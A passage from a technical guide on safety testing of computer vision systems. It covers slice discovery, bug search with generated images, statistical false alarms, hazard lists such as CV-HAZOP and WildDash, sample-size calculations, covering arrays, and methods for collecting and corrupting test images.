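A slice is a set of images that someone has to describe, and the description may be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this happens. They trained a network on COCO and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its failures to recognise aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a control, they made slices from randomly chosen errors.

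Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 images, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they described the group of images on which they thought the model did badly. Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to search for images that fitted each description, checked the matches by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on the whole class. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images (at least 15) to be checked.

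| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The checking images came from the same pool that the methods had searched, so some of the errors that suggested a description may also have helped to confirm it. The true rates could therefore be lower.

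A slice that looked convincing was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, it was correct in 60% of cases, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two methods. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 images of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the ten that the model missed, which makes the model appear to fail on all such images although it recognises 90% of them.

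The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each slice, and all three meant the same group for only 25% of the slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30%, they gave three different answers. Disagreement is useful for a hazard list if the team checks every description, not just the most popular one.

### Searching with generated images

A test set can't reveal a weakness in a situation that none of its images show. A text-to-image model can generate such situations on request. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used one to test a ResNet-50 classifier:

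1. The generator produces many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier's error rate on these is the baseline.
2. A captioning model describes the images that the classifier got wrong. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus and a yellow flower.
3. The generator produces new images from the caption, and the program checks whether the error rate is higher than before.
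4. The program tries each sentence of the caption separately and removes adjectives, to find the shortest description that still causes the errors. Here it was "it is on a flower".

The table shows the results for three classes. Wiles and colleagues ignored confusions between closely related classes, which is one reason the rates are so low.

| Object | Condition found | All errors, plain prompt | All errors, with condition | Specific mistake | Mistake, plain prompt | Mistake, with condition |
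|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Green background | 0.11% | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | On a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | In a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The method can find very rare mistakes, but it may need millions of images. Wiles and colleagues generated images until 20 showed the specific mistake, which takes about nine million images of Persian cats at a rate of 0.00022%. Mistaking flies for bees is much easier to study when the flies are on flowers, because about 2,800 images are enough to find 20 mistakes.

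A team that knows its conditions of use can search more directly, by listing attributes and combining them in prompts. For pedestrians, eight kinds of clothing, six poses, five backgrounds and five camera angles make 1,200 combinations. The team can start with 48 well-chosen prompts, which are enough to show every pair of values together at least once. If accuracy drops for one pair, such as dark clothing and lying down, the team generates more images with that pair. The first round can still miss a weakness that appears only when three particular values are combined.

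### Errors that belong to the generator

Image generators make mistakes too. If the prompt asks for a fly on a flower and the generator draws a bee, a classifier that answers "bee" is right, but the program counts an error. This matters most when error rates are low. If the generator drew a bee in one of every 139 such images, that alone would account for the 0.72% in the table, even with a perfect classifier.

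Someone who doesn't know the classifier's answers should therefore look at every image behind a finding and write down what it shows. There are usually few, in this case 20. The same person should also look at a random sample of the images the classifier got right. If half the images of crayfish "in a net" contain no net, the measured rate mixes two situations and probably understates the weakness.

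Wiles and colleagues repeated their tests with other generators and with real photographs from Google Image Search, and found similar failures. The photographs are stronger evidence than the other generators because most generators were trained on similar collections of web images. Insects on flowers in those collections are often bees, so two generators may produce the same wrong insect. Generated images can also contain faint patterns that no camera produces, and these may affect a network's output. A team should treat a finding as provisional until it has reproduced it in real photographs.

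### Choosing the next test step by step

Slice discovery normally runs once and leaves people to interpret the result. In interactive testing, a person can follow up a suspicion immediately. The tester types a description, such as "stop signs in snow", and a program retrieves matching images from a large collection. The tester removes those that don't fit and checks the model's answers. If the model does badly, the tester tries narrower descriptions to find out whether the snow on the sign or the white background causes the errors.

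Johnson and colleagues retrieved images using a method from Gao and colleagues' 2022 human-in-the-loop work. Several students in the study wanted to see more images while writing their descriptions, and one wanted to know how good the description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a program should also retrieve counterexamples, such as snowy stop signs that the model did recognise, because people tend to look for confirmation. They didn't test whether this helps.

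A language model can take over the tester's part. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in the right order without hitting obstacles. It finds its way with a range sensor that has seven beams, not with a camera, but the same loop could drive a camera simulator:

1. One language model writes a scenario, which specifies the positions of the tiles and obstacles.
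2. A different language model criticises it, and the first one revises it.
3. The robot attempts the scenario 50 times in simulation.
4. If it succeeds in 45 attempts or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes a similar scenario. Otherwise it writes one that differs from recent scenarios.

Hodge and colleagues generated 512 scenarios in this way and compared them with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed about 80% of its attempts in the random scenarios. In the language models' scenarios, it completed fewer attempts and had more collisions. The worst scenario placed a dense cluster of obstacles near the start. In 50 attempts at it, the robot had 89 collisions, ran out of time 15 times and went to a wrong tile seven times.

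The comparison doesn't show how much the language models contributed. They usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random scenarios had between one and 20 tiles. More obstacles and tiles make a scenario harder however they are arranged. A fairer control would place ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random. Some scenarios had more than ten obstacles, contrary to the instructions, and a failure in one of these isn't evidence of how the robot performs in the conditions it was designed for.

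The language models also covered less of the arena. They tended to place obstacles in regular patterns, such as circles and blocking lines, and left some areas mostly empty. Hodge and colleagues recommend using language models in addition to random tests.

Hodge and colleagues look for the causes of failures by finding common themes in the language model's descriptions of the scenarios. These descriptions give the intended effect of each scenario, which may differ from what happened. One revised scenario was described as more reliable because it had fewer obstacles near the start. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but the number of attempts that ran out of time rose from two to 15.

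### The false alarm problem

All these methods examine many groups of images, and some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the objects in each of 1,000 groups, so no group is a weakness. A tester takes 15 images from each group, with one object per image, and reports a weakness if the detector finds seven objects or fewer. Each group has a 5% chance of being reported, so the tester reports about 50 false weaknesses.

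A team can reach 1,000 groups by labelling its images with only 20 properties, such as "wet road" or "person carrying something", because 20 properties form 1,140 combinations of three.

Now add 20 groups with a real weakness, in which the detector finds only 40% of the objects. The same rule catches about 16 of them. The tester has 66 findings, and three-quarters of them are false. There are two common remedies:

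- **Fresh images:** the tester collects 15 new images for each of the 66 findings and applies the rule again. About 13 real weaknesses and two or three false ones remain.
- **A stricter limit:** the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups. The detector then has to miss at least 13 of the 15 objects in a group before the tester may report it, and the chance of even one false finding is at most 5%. But the rule would probably catch one of the 20 real weaknesses or none. With 60 images per group it would catch most of them.

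Fresh images are usually the better choice for a hazard list, because the team needs them for only 66 groups, while the correction needs larger samples for every group.

A correction also can't validate a slice that a method built from errors. In the zebra example, the model failed on all ten images, which would pass any statistical test, but only because the method selected the failures. The team has to collect new images of zebras with people, without looking at the model's answers, and measure accuracy on all of them. This applies particularly to methods such as *CB-SLICE*, which use only errors.

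The fresh images must be independent of the original ones, because frames from the same video, or photographs of the same street on the same afternoon, can share an accidental feature that caused the original errors. The team should also write down the description and the pass mark before collecting the images. Otherwise, it may be tempted to change "cyclists in the rain" to "cyclists in heavy rain at dusk" after seeing the results, and the new description would need another set of images.

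### Turning a finding into a hazard entry

Once a finding has passed these checks, the team adds it to the hazard list with four pieces of information. The fly on the flower could have the following entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A fly sits on a flower, fully visible and in focus |
| Suspected cause | The network has learned to associate insects on flowers with bees |
| Evidence | Errors rise from 0.48% to 4.11% in generated images, and mistakes for a bee from 0.0014% to 0.72%; similar failures occur with other generators and real photographs |
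| Reproducible example | Saved images with the model's answers, the exact version of the model, and a matching image of a fly on a leaf |

As with any entry on the list, the condition has to be specific enough to photograph, so "cluster 17" and "difficult insects" are too vague. The team should save the generated images themselves, since the same prompt may produce different images after the generator is updated.

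The cause is only suspected until someone tests it separately. For the fly, the team could photograph bees on bare ground and see whether the network mistakes them for flies. Hodge and colleagues record similar information for their robot. In one entry, the robot hits things behind it when it has to reverse out of a blocked position, and the suspected cause is that it has no rear sensor. Adding one in the simulator would show whether this is right.

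Before adding an entry, the team checks whether the list already covers it. For example, the shadowed faces that d'Eon and colleagues found would probably fall under an existing visual hazard. The finding is still useful because it shows that the hazard affects this model. The team can use the same form for failures reported from operation.

An entry should stay on the list after developers fix the weakness. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which repairing one weakness often made a model worse on others. After each retraining, developers should test every entry again and repeat the search, because the new model may fail where the old one did not.

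## Turning the hazard list into a test plan

By this stage a team has a long list of visual hazards, suspected design weaknesses and findings from the trained model, but few of the entries are tests yet. An entry such as "particles move faster than expected" doesn't specify which camera to use, how many pictures to collect or which answer counts as a failure. To settle these points, the team first defines what the system has to do.

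### Defining the task

WildDash, a public benchmark of driving scenes by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, is a good example to follow because they wrote down the task before they selected the hazards. The task is to give every pixel of one colour image the single best label from a fixed set of classes such as road, person and traffic light. Every image shows the traffic ahead of a vehicle from roughly the viewpoint of a driver or front passenger. The camera may be behind the windscreen or outside the vehicle.

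Most of the classes come from Cityscapes, a dataset that covers mainly German cities, with added rules for the rest of the world. A motorised rickshaw counts as a motorcycle unless its main purpose is transport, in which case it counts as a truck. A trailer gets the label of the vehicle pulling it. Without such rules, two annotators could give the same rickshaw different labels, and a system's score would depend on who labelled the image.

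The definition also determines which hazards apply. Because a WildDash system sees only one image, the group removed most hazards that involve time. A team whose product processes video would have to keep them on its list, along with weaknesses such as the tracking rule in the Tempe crash.

An input outside the definition can serve as a **negative test case**, where the system should report that it can't answer. The hidden part of WildDash has 141 ordinary test cases and 15 negative ones, including an aquarium, a close-up of a white wall and an upside-down street. The boundary between ordinary and negative cases isn't always clear. A person could still label the upside-down street correctly, so WildDash accepts either the correct labels or a refusal.

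WildDash sets no limits on weather, darkness or distance, but a car maker has to. Heavy rain is an ordinary test case if the car must drive in it, and a negative test case if the system should hand control back to the driver. Aviation engineers define such limits numerically. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that warns of other aircraft up to 56,000 feet away and up to 55 seconds before the closest approach. A driving team could set similar limits for rainfall, brightness and the distance to a pedestrian.

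### Removing entries that don't apply

For their experiment, Zendel and colleagues had six experts go through all 947 entries of CV-HAZOP. The stereo vision task was to calculate distances from two synchronised greyscale cameras, without using earlier frames, in indoor rooms and on roads, including roads in rain, snow and fog.

| Decision | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 552 | 58% |
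| Undecidable from the images | 106 | 11% |
| Relevant | 289 | 31% |

The experts could not judge the 106 undecidable entries from the existing test images because they needed more background knowledge. Continuing with only the 289 relevant entries was reasonable for a proof of concept. In a safety project, dropping the 106 would be a mistake, because a hazard that nobody can see in a picture may still affect the system. If all 106 mattered, a test set covering all 289 relevant hazards would still miss more than a quarter of the full list.

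Each undecidable entry needs a person responsible for finding the missing evidence. For example, a picture from a camera that applies the wrong brightness curve may look like it was taken on an ordinary dull day, but the team can find out from the camera's log or its manufacturer whether the fault occurs. They can also apply the wrong curve in the laboratory and take pictures with it. Until someone has an answer, the entry should stay in the plan as an open question.

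*Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, a later study of stereo datasets by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, filtered the list again. The group excluded most hazards that involve time, which left about 750 entries, and quickly reduced these to 350. After discussion and rewording, 117 remained. Some of the others were dropped as too extreme, and many turned out to describe the same stereo problem as another entry.

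A team should record why it deletes each entry. A duplicate can stay deleted, but the team may have to restore an entry it removed as "too extreme for our roads" when the company starts selling the car in Norway.

### Rewording entries so that annotators agree

Zendel and colleagues' rule is to write down as precisely as possible what a test image must show. The table simplifies five entries from the *Supplemental Material* by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017).

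| Entry | Generic meaning | Wording for stereo vision |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | The medium is optically thicker than expected | Fog or haze reduces visibility with distance |
| 244 | Particles are larger than expected | Hailstones, snowflakes or raindrops look like parts of the scene |
| 310 | An object is larger than expected | Two similar objects of different sizes look equally large and lie on the same epipolar line |
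| 383 | An object's shape is completely different from what was expected | A house front has a regular grid of windows |
| 63 | A light source moves faster than expected | A long, thin lamp, such as a neon tube, overexposes part of the image |

The epipolar line is the line in one picture along which a stereo algorithm searches for the match to a point in the other. Two similar objects can confuse the algorithm only if they lie on the same epipolar line, so the new wording of entry 310 is based on how the algorithm works as well as what the scene looks like.

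Entry 63 shows how rewording can change a hazard. The generic entry concerns a moving lamp, but the reworded one concerns a neon tube, which stands still. The two may look alike in a single picture, but a system that processes video needs a test with a lamp that moves. The team should keep the original meaning next to the new wording.

To check the wording, two people can independently mark which of the same 100 images show the hazard. The share of images on which they agree can be misleading when a hazard is rare. If each person marks five images with no overlap, they still agree on 90 of the 100. A better measure is how many of the images marked by either person were marked by both, which here is none out of ten.

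Zendel and colleagues had at least two people analyse each dataset and left disputed entries out of the evaluation. They also found that a list needs revision after its first use. For a safety test, it is better to reword a disputed entry than to drop it, because subtle hazards are the most likely to cause disagreement.

The wording should also state how much of the image the hazard must affect. The group suggests, for example, 1/64, which is 180 by 180 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 image. This suits fog or glare, but it would exclude the pedestrian 100 metres away in the earlier example, who covers about 85 pixels, so each entry needs its own minimum.

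WildDash rates the severity of each hazard in each image as none, low or high. The rating is high if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes the appearance of people or vehicles. Annotators can apply this rule without seeing a system's answers, but they may disagree about what "large parts" means. A threshold such as "at least a quarter of the image" would reduce the disagreement.

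### Merging hazards into clusters

Zendel and colleagues would ideally have scored every hazard separately, but they merged their entries into ten clusters for two reasons. They could not find enough real images for many hazards, and annotators can't always identify the cause of what they see. A blurred picture, for example, may come from a moving camera or poor focus.

| Cluster | What it includes |
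|---|---|
| Blur | Motion, poor focus, compression |
| Coverage | Things that cover the road or change its appearance |
| Distortion | Lens effects, such as those of a wide-angle lens |
| Hood | The car's own bonnet in the picture |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden by others or cut off by the image border |
| Overexposure | Areas that are too bright, glare, halos |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain, snow |
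| Underexposure | Dark areas, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual-looking members of a class |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections of the car's interior |

Merging hazards into clusters makes scoring possible, but it can hide a failure. Suppose the "particles" cluster has 60 images with fog, 30 with rain and 10 with snow, and a detector finds the pedestrian in 57 of the fog images, 27 of the rain images and 2 of the snow images. It scores 86% for the cluster, even though it misses the pedestrian in 8 of the 10 snow images. The WildDash group found that this cluster mixed effects that were too different, and planned to split it in two.

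The clusters also mostly cover hazards that people can see. Only "variations" is mainly about what the algorithm has learned. An annotator can't tell from a clear photograph that a network will delete one of two overlapping boxes. Such a scheme therefore leaves out most algorithmic weaknesses, and the test plan needs a separate part for them.

A team can reduce the loss of detail from clustering by storing each image's entry number as well as its cluster. It can report scores by cluster at first, and report snow and fog separately once it has enough images of both.

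### Writing a test case for an algorithmic weakness

One picture that meets one condition is often enough to test for a visual hazard, but testing for an algorithmic weakness usually requires matched pictures, as in the tests described earlier. The table shows one test case of each kind.

| | Low sun | Reliance on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cause | Glare hides the pedestrian | The network recognises pedestrians partly by the pavement behind them |
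| Images | A pedestrian ahead, with the sun less than 10 degrees from the centre of the view | The same person with a pavement in view and without one |
| What stays the same | Nothing has to | Distance, pose, clothing, light and camera |
| Sign of the hazard or weakness | The system misses the pedestrian | The system finds the person with the pavement and misses the person without it |
| Result that needs another explanation | The system also misses the person when the sun is behind the camera | The system misses the person in both pictures |

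The plan must treat the two pictures as one test case. If someone removes one of them to save space, the other becomes an ordinary picture of a pedestrian. Some tests need more than two pictures. A test for a background shortcut needs all four combinations of object and background, and a test of the Tempe tracking rule needs a video in which the person's label changes as they cross the road.

### How many images each test needs

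A single image can reveal a weakness, but measuring how often the system fails takes more images. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that one test case per hazard is too few for statistics. The number needed depends on what the team wants to prove.

Suppose it wants to show that a detector fails in less than 1% of cases in fog. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the detector would pass n independent tests in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The team needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

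0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A team needs 299 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To allow one failure, it has to plan for 473 cases from the start. It can't simply add images after seeing a failure at case 250, because the calculation assumes that the number of cases was fixed in advance.

A detector that only just meets the requirement will rarely pass. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

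Teams merge hazards to reduce the number of test images. Testing each of the 289 relevant stereo entries separately would take 289 × 299 = 86,411 images, if each image counted for only one hazard. Merging the entries into ten clusters would reduce this to 2,990.

Because the test cases must be independent, a team can't count many frames from the same video as separate cases. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within one video are. With m frames per video, n frames are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If a team takes ten frames from each of 30 videos and ρ is 0.5, its 300 frames are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Even if the system fails on none of them, the team can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

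A comparison needs a different calculation. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clear weather, and the team wants to notice if fog reduces this to 80%. The number of images for each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.8. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real drop of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 clear and 200 foggy images. A drop from 90% to 85% takes about 680 per group.

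The first version of WildDash was small by this standard. If its 141 ordinary benchmark images were split evenly among a cluster's three severity levels, each level would have 47. With each image scored pass or fail, 47 images are enough to detect a drop in the pass rate from 90% to about 66% with the same power.

Pairs need fewer images, because each picture has its own control. Suppose a detector gives these results for 100 pairs in the pavement test:

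| | Finds the person without the pavement | Misses the person without the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds the person with the pavement** | 78 | 10 |
| **Misses the person with the pavement** | 2 | 10 |

The detector finds 88 people with the pavement and 80 without it. If these were two unrelated groups of 100 images, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A paired test uses only the 12 pairs with different results. If the pavement had no effect, these would split like 12 coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would have a probability of 3.9%. To detect a drop from 90% to 80%, with 2% of pairs again changing in the opposite direction, the team needs about 108 pairs.

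### Covering combinations of hazards

These calculations treat each hazard separately, but a system that handles rain alone and darkness alone may fail when they occur together. Ten hazards at three levels have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many to photograph. There are only 405 pairs of settings, such as "high blur and low occlusion", because ten hazards form 45 pairs and each pair has nine combinations of levels.

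One picture covers 45 of these pairs of settings at once, because it has a level for every hazard. A **covering array** uses this to keep the test set small. It is a table with one row per test and one column per factor. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) defines an array as having strength t if, for any t columns, every combination of values appears in at least one row. An array of strength 2 therefore covers all pairs. The following array does this for four hazards with nine images, whereas testing every combination would take 81.

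| Image | Glare | Rain | Blur | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | None |
| 2 | None | Low | Low | High |
| 3 | None | High | High | Low |
| 4 | Low | None | Low | Low |
| 5 | Low | Low | High | None |
| 6 | Low | High | None | High |
| 7 | High | None | High | High |
| 8 | High | Low | None | Low |
| 9 | High | High | Low | None |

Fifteen images are enough for ten hazards. The team divides the hazards into four groups of two or three and assigns each group to one column of the same nine rows. In each row, all the hazards in a group take the level shown in that group's column. These nine images cover every pair of levels for hazards in different groups. Six more images cover the remaining pairs within groups by giving the hazards in each group the levels none, low and high in all six possible orders.

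The smallest known array for ten hazards at three levels has 14 rows, so the simple method needs only one extra image. The US standards institute NIST notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. NIST publishes ready-made arrays, and the free mathematics software SageMath, as described in its *Covering arrays* page, can build an array of the smallest known size. The usual reference for record sizes is Colbourn's tables. These had gone offline when Grömping wrote *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, which gives the address of a temporary copy.

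Some rows may be impossible to photograph. For example, a picture can't be both severely overexposed and severely underexposed over its whole area. The team should replace such a row instead of deleting it, because the row also covers 44 other pairs.

A covering array can show that a combination of hazards causes failures, but it can't measure how often. To have at least 299 images for every pair of settings, the team would have to repeat the 15-image plan 299 times with different scenes, which takes 4,485 images. An average image in the plan also contains six or seven of the ten hazards, so a failure doesn't show which of them caused it. To find out, the team has to test follow-up images that remove one hazard at a time.

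The array also gives common and rare conditions similar weight. According to Stefani and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to cover pairs of operating parameters and to check separately that the data follow the intended distribution. In their example, the test data filled about 90% of the intervals for the height difference between two aircraft. The data still failed the distribution check, because most of the height differences were within 500 feet of zero and the intended distribution was much wider.

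### When pairs are not enough

Some failures occur only when three conditions are combined. A detector might find a pedestrian in any two of rain, darkness and oncoming headlights, but miss one when all three occur together. Ten hazards with three levels each give 120 × 27 = 3,240 three-way combinations of settings. One image covers 120 of them, so 15 images cover at most 1,800, or 56%.

Covering all triples of ten hazards takes at least 27 images, and in practice more. A team can often save effort by testing triples only among a few hazards that are likely to interact, which a fault tree can help identify. For example, the team can test all 27 combinations of rain, darkness and headlights, and cover everything else in pairs.

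A covering array of any strength also leaves out the order of events. Driving out of a tunnel into bright sun involves the same two light levels as driving from bright sun into a tunnel, but the camera has to adjust in the opposite direction. If order matters, the team has to include both sequences as separate test cases.

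## Collecting and labelling the test images

Once the plan is written, the team has to find or make a picture for every test case and decide the right answer for each picture. There are five ways to get pictures, and most teams need several of them because a method that suits one hazard may be useless for another.

| Method | Cost | Control over severity | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
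| Searching existing footage | Hours of viewing | None | Real | Rare hazards are missing |
| Staging scenes | Equipment and people for every scene | Good for objects and lamps, poor for weather | Real, but often too tidy | Distances and props differ from those on the road |
| Rendering | Virtual scenes, then very little per image | Exact | Depends on the scenes and the software | The software simplifies how light behaves |
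| Corrupting real pictures | Very little | Exact, but often without physical units | Varies by hazard | The effect ignores distance |
| Generating pictures | Computing time and human checks | Loose | Often convincing | Objects change along with the weather |

### Searching existing footage

For WildDash, Zendel and colleagues searched YouTube for dashcam videos whose makers had released them under an open licence or given permission to use them. Each video had to show the view ahead and at least one hazard, with some frames before and after the hazard so that the group could later extend the dataset to moving scenes.

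They picked about 1,800 frames and recorded the surroundings, the road layout and the severity of each hazard. From these they chose 70 test cases for a public set and the 141 ordinary ones for the hidden set, with a mix of countries, seasons and driving situations. An annotation service produced the ground truth, and the group spent many more hours making it consistent.

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, by Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, describes WildDash 2, the much larger successor to WildDash. Its 5,032 scenes come from dashcam videos from more than 150 countries. Over 2,000 of the scenes are from regions that driving datasets usually neglect, such as Africa and Oceania.

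Even a search on this scale left gaps. Only 0.5% of the frames, or about 25, show a severe case of an unusual vehicle or unusual clothing. Severe fog, rain or snow appears in 1.9%, and severe lens distortion in 0.1%. Rain is hard to find in still pictures because drops in the air are often invisible, and water on the windscreen counts as a different hazard. The group also couldn't get reliable depth from other people's videos, so the dataset can't be used to test distance measurement.

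Blurring faces to comply with privacy rules can also damage test images, because a network trained on blurred faces may learn to recognise blurred blobs as faces. The group therefore left faces unblurred and gave access only to registered researchers.

### When a detector chooses the images

The WildDash 2 group trained ten networks, one for each hazard cluster, to sort frames into "none", "low" and "high". For six of the clusters, including glare, darkness and dirty windscreens, these detectors cut the work of finding interesting frames about tenfold.

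The detectors' accuracy is misleading. The detector for unusual objects was right on 94.4% of the validation frames, but it missed 56 of the 64 that contained such an object, and always outputting "none" would have scored 94.0%. The overexposure detector had an accuracy of 91.4%, but it classed 27 of the 90 severely overexposed frames as "none", so a team relying on it would miss almost a third of such frames.

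The lost third of the frames is unlikely to be a random sample. A detector tends to miss glare that looks different from the glare in its training images, and the vision system under test may also fail more often on those frames. Suppose there are 1,000 frames with severe glare. The detector finds 700, on which the system fails 20% of the time, and misses 300, on which it fails 50% of the time. The failure rate on the test set is 20%, but the true rate across all 1,000 frames is 29%.

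A team can reduce this bias by also selecting frames without looking at the pictures. Weather records show when it was foggy, and the time, position and direction of travel show when the sun was low ahead. People should also check a random sample of the frames that the detector rejected.

### Rendering scenes

Rendering lets a team change one property and keep the rest of the picture the same. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016) used a game engine to do this for stereo vision in *UnrealStereo*. They made a television screen shinier by lowering the roughness of its material, a glass door more transparent by lowering its opacity, and a wall plainer by changing the scale of its texture. They also bought six ready-made virtual environments and recorded 10,825 image pairs in them. Such environments cost less than $50 or are free.

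Because the software has data on every object's position and material, it can mark the hazard regions automatically. A person enters the material of each object only once, whereas the evaluators in the CV-HAZOP experiment had to outline hazards by hand.

Control over severity mattered when the group compared two algorithms on surfaces with little texture. The table shows the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than three pixels.

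| Algorithm | Rendered, medium | Rendered, high | KITTI | Middlebury 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoR, which combines evidence over large regions | 20.0% | 79.9% | 14.3% | 59.0% |
| DispNetC, a neural network | 81.0% | 80.9% | 32.0% | 31.8% |

CoR works on moderately plain walls but fails on very plain ones, while DispNetC does badly on both. On real images, CoR does better than DispNetC on KITTI but worse on Middlebury. Zhang and colleagues think the plain surfaces in Middlebury are probably more extreme than those in KITTI. Algorithms can therefore rank in opposite orders on two test sets that include the same hazard, so the plan should specify several severities of each important hazard.

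*FogDrive* (2026) applies the same idea to weather, using a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog and several types of sensor, since nobody can set real fog to a chosen density. It mentions an earlier collection, Foggy Driving, that has only 101 labelled images of real fog. Passing on all 101 would show only that a system's failure rate is below about 3%.

### Corrupting real pictures

A program can also add a hazard to an ordinary photograph. *DRIVE-C* (2026) describes a dataset of real driving footage with software-added degradations at several severity levels. The objects stay in place, so the clean and damaged pictures form a matched pair and can share labels.

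The severity levels are often arbitrary. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving with vision-language models, takes its snow levels for camera images from a software library's presets (1, 3 and 5). It sets fog in lidar data to 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these are the usual scattering coefficients per metre, they correspond to visibility of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. A car maker can compare a visibility of 50 metres with a braking distance, but cannot do the same with "snow level 5".

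*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) traces this difference to the purposes of the methods. Corruption benchmarks add fog to stress a model, while physically based simulations try to reproduce the atmosphere and vary the fog by density, distance or visibility. The standard formula for the brightness I of an object at distance d in fog is

I = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

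where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β is the scattering coefficient. At a β of 0.02, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. Software that doesn't know the distances can't reproduce this difference, and may put the same white veil over the nearest car and the farthest pedestrian.

A person's size in the image also matters, because a five-pixel blur barely affects someone who fills the picture but can erase someone in the distance. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, therefore sets severity relative to the typical spacing between heads in each image. A team working on driving systems could use the pedestrian's height in the image.

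Corruption is particularly useful for faults inside the sensor, which dashcam videos rarely document. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, released a toolkit with 94 routines for injecting faults: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They sort the faults by origin into five groups:

- **Hardware**, such as dead pixels
- **Environment**, such as mud on the lens
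- **Calibration**, such as a wrong white balance
- **Software**, such as a failure to reconstruct colours from the raw sensor data
- **Combinations**, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture

Each fault has four severity levels and can occur in bursts of consecutive frames, with a label on every frame. The bursts let a team test how quickly a system notices a fault and whether it recovers. The toolkit imitates the symptoms of a fault, which Possenti and colleagues illustrate with qualitative examples. Before relying on the severity levels, a team should compare a few injected faults with recordings from sensors that have the same faults.

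### Generating pictures

Image generators can produce a scene from a description, though they may include the wrong objects, as described earlier. They can also change the weather in an existing picture. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a process that first replays the same simulated drive in clear and bad weather to produce matching pairs of images. Generative networks then help add fog, rain, snow or darkness to real pictures taken in clear weather.

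A segmentation model trained on the real clear pictures and the generated ones reached a mean IoU of 78.57% on real pictures taken in bad conditions. This shows that the generated pictures are good for training, but testing requires a higher standard. A model can learn from snow that looks slightly wrong, but if it fails on such snow in a test, the tester can't tell whether it would fail on real snow.

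Generators can also reproduce errors in the simulated data they are trained on. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) presents a network that generates lidar scans for several conditions and is trained on both real and physically simulated scans. If the simulated fog is wrong, the generated fog may be wrong in the same way.

People also have to check whether the original labels still apply. A generator that adds snow may turn a distant cyclist into a post while the label remains "cyclist". In both generated and corrupted images, fog can hide a pedestrian completely. Nobody could then give the labelled answer, so the image belongs among the negative cases.

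### Do artificial hazards predict results on real ones?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They applied 15 standard corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at the middle of five severity levels. They then correlated the models' mean IoU on these images with their results on ACDC, a dataset of real driving scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of results lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

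| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

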